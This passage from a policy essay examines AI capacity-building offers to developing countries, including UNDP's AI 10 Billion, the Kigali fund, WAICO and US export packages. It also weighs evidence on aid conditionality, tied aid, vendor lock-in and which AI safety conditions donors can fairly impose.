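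Most of this money would not be new aid. UNDP says the capital already exists among governments, development banks and private investors and "needs a shared focus". Split equally among twenty countries, $1 billion a year would give each $50 million, much more than the UN fund could offer. But investors will want a return, which a testing team doesn't generate.

The initiative's projected results also look optimistic. UNDP says it can contribute to 25 million jobs, but $10 billion works out to only $400 per job, which is plausible only if other people's spending creates most of them. The promised uses include AI that helps clinics decide how to treat patients, but the announcement doesn't mention testing it.

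In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI infrastructure, companies, skills and research, with money from public, private and philanthropic sources. The fund would be about six hundred times the size of the British and Canadian collaboration, but the $60 billion was a target, without the named donors that the collaboration had.

The UN-supported network of capacity-building centres is growing with little money. Global Issues reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July 2026, up from 14 in February. Nominating an existing university costs a government almost nothing. The network could still be valuable if, for example, a centre in India shared its methods for testing speech tools with one in Ghana.

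The New Delhi summit produced mostly voluntary promises. Governments supported a non-binding charter on spreading access to AI's basic resources. Several leading AI companies promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their models and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. Much of that would presumably pay for data centres that Microsoft owns, so it is a business investment rather than aid, though it may build local capacity.

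| Offer | What it provides | Money | Who may receive it | What it asks for | Part played by safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and WAICO | Courses, a weather tool, regional centres; Chinese firms publish open models | No overall sum with Xi's promises | Developing countries; any state may apply to WAICO | No formal policy condition | A stated aim, but no entry requirement |
| US export programme | Packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications | Buyers pay; federal help is not guaranteed | In practice, countries where firms expect to sell | Purchase of American technology | Mainly security against theft and attack |
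| Britain and Canada | Research grants, laboratories, help with regulation | £80 million announced in 2023 with partners; some grants already at work | Mostly African researchers and public bodies | Completion of the funded work | A central aim |
| AI 10 Billion | Project preparation and meetings with investors | $1 billion a year sought; delivery only starting | Five African countries, then twenty | Projects that investors will finance | Absent from the October announcement |
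| Kigali fund | Infrastructure, companies, skills and research | $60 billion sought; no firm source of that sum | African countries | Not settled | Ethical AI as a general aim |
| UN-supported network | Exchanges between national centres | No large budget behind it | Countries that nominate a centre | A nomination | Depends on each centre |
| New Delhi promises | Wider access, usage data, tests in more languages | No common fund | Open to many countries | Voluntary participation | Testing in more languages |

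The third column adds up to more than $70 billion, but nearly all of that is money that someone hopes to raise. Finance ministers would do better to ask how much countries such as Malawi have received.

### When suppliers compete

Kenya takes part in the international testing network alongside the United States. In July it became a founding member of WAICO, and in September its president signed the Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier AI. South Africa and its president did the same. Neither country seems to think it has to choose a side.

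Both presidents joined the Chinese-led body and still asked for stricter control of frontier AI. Basu similarly describes developing countries as using Chinese products and attending Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's whole vision.

A country with two offers can use each to improve the other. For example, if an American company offers Kenya's health ministry free computing, the ministry can ask a Chinese company what it would provide before accepting. It can then ask both for permission to run independent tests, a year's notice before any shutdown and a copy of the ministry's own data. Slater argues that developing countries also have things suppliers want, including talent, data and real problems for AI to solve. They would be unwise to give away their data at the start of negotiations.

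Some evidence suggests that donors attach fewer conditions to aid when they compete. In *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), Diego Hernandez studied 54 African countries between 1980 and 2013 and found that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans when a country also received aid from China. Such competition could help a government escape a bad condition, but it could also help it escape a sensible safety condition.

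The ministry can lose its bargaining power once it has signed. Suppose an American company provides a model free for two years, when a rival would have charged $1 million a year. By the end of that period, the ministry has built its nurses' service around the free model, and moving to the rival would cost $2 million for new software, staff training and another round of safety tests. If the ministry expects to run the service for four more years, the company can charge up to $1.5 million a year before moving becomes worthwhile. At that price, the ministry would pay $2 million more over the four years than the rival would have charged, the same amount it saved during the two free years.

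If it cost only $400,000 to move, the company could charge no more than $1.1 million a year, and the ministry would keep $1.6 million of the gift. The ministry can lower the cost of moving by storing records in a common format, writing software that works with several models and owning its test set. The 500 questions that reveal a dangerous answer also make it quicker to check a replacement.

Accepting AI help from either China or the United States carries a risk of dependence. Basu writes that Huawei holds critical positions in the AI systems of several countries, which gives Beijing leverage. He adds that a Chinese language model might censor content about the right to protest wherever people use it, but acknowledges that Chinese equipment is often cheaper and quicker to install. Blablová mentions that Washington briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models,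 so a foreign hospital that relied on one of them could have lost access.

Open weights reduce the danger but don't remove it. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be allowed to download their models. If downloads were stopped, Kenya could keep the copies it had, but they would gradually fall behind newer models. The free supply may also end for commercial reasons. The economist Alicia García Herrero, also writing for CEIAS, says companies struggle to make money from models they give away.

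### Do conditions on aid change policy?

For decades, donors have paid governments to change their policies, with mostly disappointing results. The economist Paul Collier observed in 1997 that Kenya's government had sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in fifteen years. Each time it took the money and later reversed the reform.

In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), David Dollar and Jakob Svensson examined 220 reform programmes supported by the World Bank. Domestic politics, such as whether the government had been elected and how long it had held power, predicted fairly well which programmes succeeded. Dollar and Svensson found no clear effect from the number of conditions or the amount of staff time the bank spent, once they allowed for the extra attention that difficult programmes get. They concluded that the bank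 should choose reforming governments instead of trying to create them.

Results were more encouraging for the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that publishes the standards countries must meet before they can apply for its large grants. Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher (2012) found in *Does Conditionality Work?* that the prospect of this money led countries to improve their control of corruption, especially soon after the United States announced the scheme. The effect weakened as governments became less sure how much they would get and when.

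None of these studies is about AI. A law on incident reporting is much easier to pass than a reform of farm prices, and easier to ignore. Malawi's parliament could pass the law in a week to get a grant, and five years later the office that collects reports might have received none. On this evidence, a donor would do better to support a government that already wants an incident team, publish the standard in advance and pay on time.

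### What tied help costs

A donor may care less about the recipient's laws than about where it spends the money. Tied aid must be spent on goods or services from the donor country. Catrinus Jepma's 1991 study for the OECD, *The Tying of Aid*, estimated that tying raises the cost of what the recipient buys by 15 to 30 percent. At those rates, a tied grant of $10 million buys what would cost $7.7 million to $8.7 million on the open market.

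In 2001 the OECD's donors agreed to untie most aid to the least developed countries, but they let each donor decide whether to untie technical cooperation. This includes training and expert advice, which make up a large part of AI capacity-building, so a donor can comply with the agreement and still require Malawi to hire the donor's own consultants. China is not a party to the agreement, and its concessional loans have generally required borrowers to spend at least half the money on Chinese goods and services.

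The old estimates are probably too low for AI because they measure only the price of the first purchase. A country that accepts a tied tractor can buy a different make next time, but one that accepts a tied cloud service may have to pay to switch providers, as the nurses' service did. Computing credits that only one company will honour are also tied aid, even if the donor calls them a gift.

### Which safety conditions are fair?

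Many governments would object to any safety condition, arguing that their own voters and courts should decide what AI the country allows. Their history with the World Bank gives them reason to be suspicious of donors' conditions. They could also point out that the United States doesn't require its own developers to meet many of the standards that donors might want to impose on Malawi, which makes the conditions look more like a way to control countries too poor to refuse than a way to keep AI safe.

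That objection is strong when it protects a country's people from foreign pressure, but much weaker when a government uses it to shield itself from them. Caster argues that, in practice, China's idea of sovereignty over the internet and AI means deferring to state control of information. A minister may also appeal to sovereignty when refusing to let anyone test a police surveillance system.

Donors can also reply, with good reason, that help without standards can spread unsafe systems. If a donor gives Malawi a medical chatbot and a patient dies after taking the dose it recommends, the donor helped cause the death. Blablová cites studies finding that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so an untested model may be a poor choice even if it is cheap. She adds that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter testing.

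Both sides can be partly right because they may have different conditions in mind. A condition can govern either how the recipient uses the gift or the country's wider policy.

| Help on offer | Condition on using the gift | Condition on wider policy |
|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot | Test it in Chichewa before nurses use it | Ban medical chatbots from rival countries |
| Shared chips | Keep records of who uses them | Adopt the donor's export controls |
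| A speech tool for farmers | Keep the recordings away from the police | Rewrite the law on policing |
| An incident team | Spend the budget on investigators | Support the donor's position at the UN |

The conditions in the middle column are easier to justify because they address harm the gift itself could cause. They are also easier to check. A donor can read the results of a Chichewa test but would struggle to find out whether a new policing law had changed anything in a village police station. A country that dislikes a condition on a chatbot can also turn down the chatbot without losing anything else.

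If existing law lets the police seize the farmers' recordings, a condition on the gift has no effect unless the law changes. The donor can then refuse to pay for the recordings, but it shouldn't demand a new law in exchange for unrelated aid.

Two further rules would make such conditions fairer. First, donors should accept duties of their own, so that a company that insists on testing must also give the testers access and fix the problems they find. Second, help with safety should be largely unconditional. If a donor refused to train incident investigators until Malawi passed a safety law, Malawi would have neither the law nor the investigators, and its neighbours would also be worse off. The donor need only require the ministry to spend the money on investigators.

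### Macron's price for market access

At Bridgetown, Emmanuel Macron suggested that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. Unlike an aid condition, this would not require France to pay anybody, and the pressure would last as long as companies wanted to sell in those markets. It would therefore be a much stronger incentive than most grants.

The declaration that leaders signed in Paris is milder. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes a "structured framework for cooperation". After the meeting, Macron set out three priorities, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers. All three mainly place demands on the companies that build frontier models, and it would make sense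 for a market condition to apply to those companies too.

The burden of excluding non-signatories' models could easily fall on companies that build products with them. Suppose a company in Nairobi builds a credit-scoring service on Alibaba's Qwen and wants to sell it to a bank in Lyon. No Chinese developer was among the Paris Call's original signatories. If France admitted only products based on signatories' models, the Kenyan company would lose the sale because Alibaba had not signed. It could rebuild the service on a model from Mistral, a French company that did sign. That might improve safety, but Kenyans could reasonably notice that a French company had gained from the rule.

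Digi.no's *Macron* reports that, at the close of the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Macron said several democratic powers, which he didn't name, would start building a platform for common AI standards. If the group consisted mostly of G7 members, Kenya would have to meet standards it had little part in writing. Many developing countries already have this complaint about AI governance.

A fairer version would base market access on the product rather than the signature. France could require every credit-scoring service, French or foreign, to pass the same independent safety tests, whichever model it used. The Kenyan company could then enter the market without relying on Alibaba's diplomacy, but it would still have to pay for the tests. If they cost $50,000 and the company expected to earn $200,000 from the bank, testing would take a quarter of that revenue, while a large American competitor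 could easily afford it. France could deal with this by paying for an accredited testing laboratory in Nairobi and accepting its results in Lyon.
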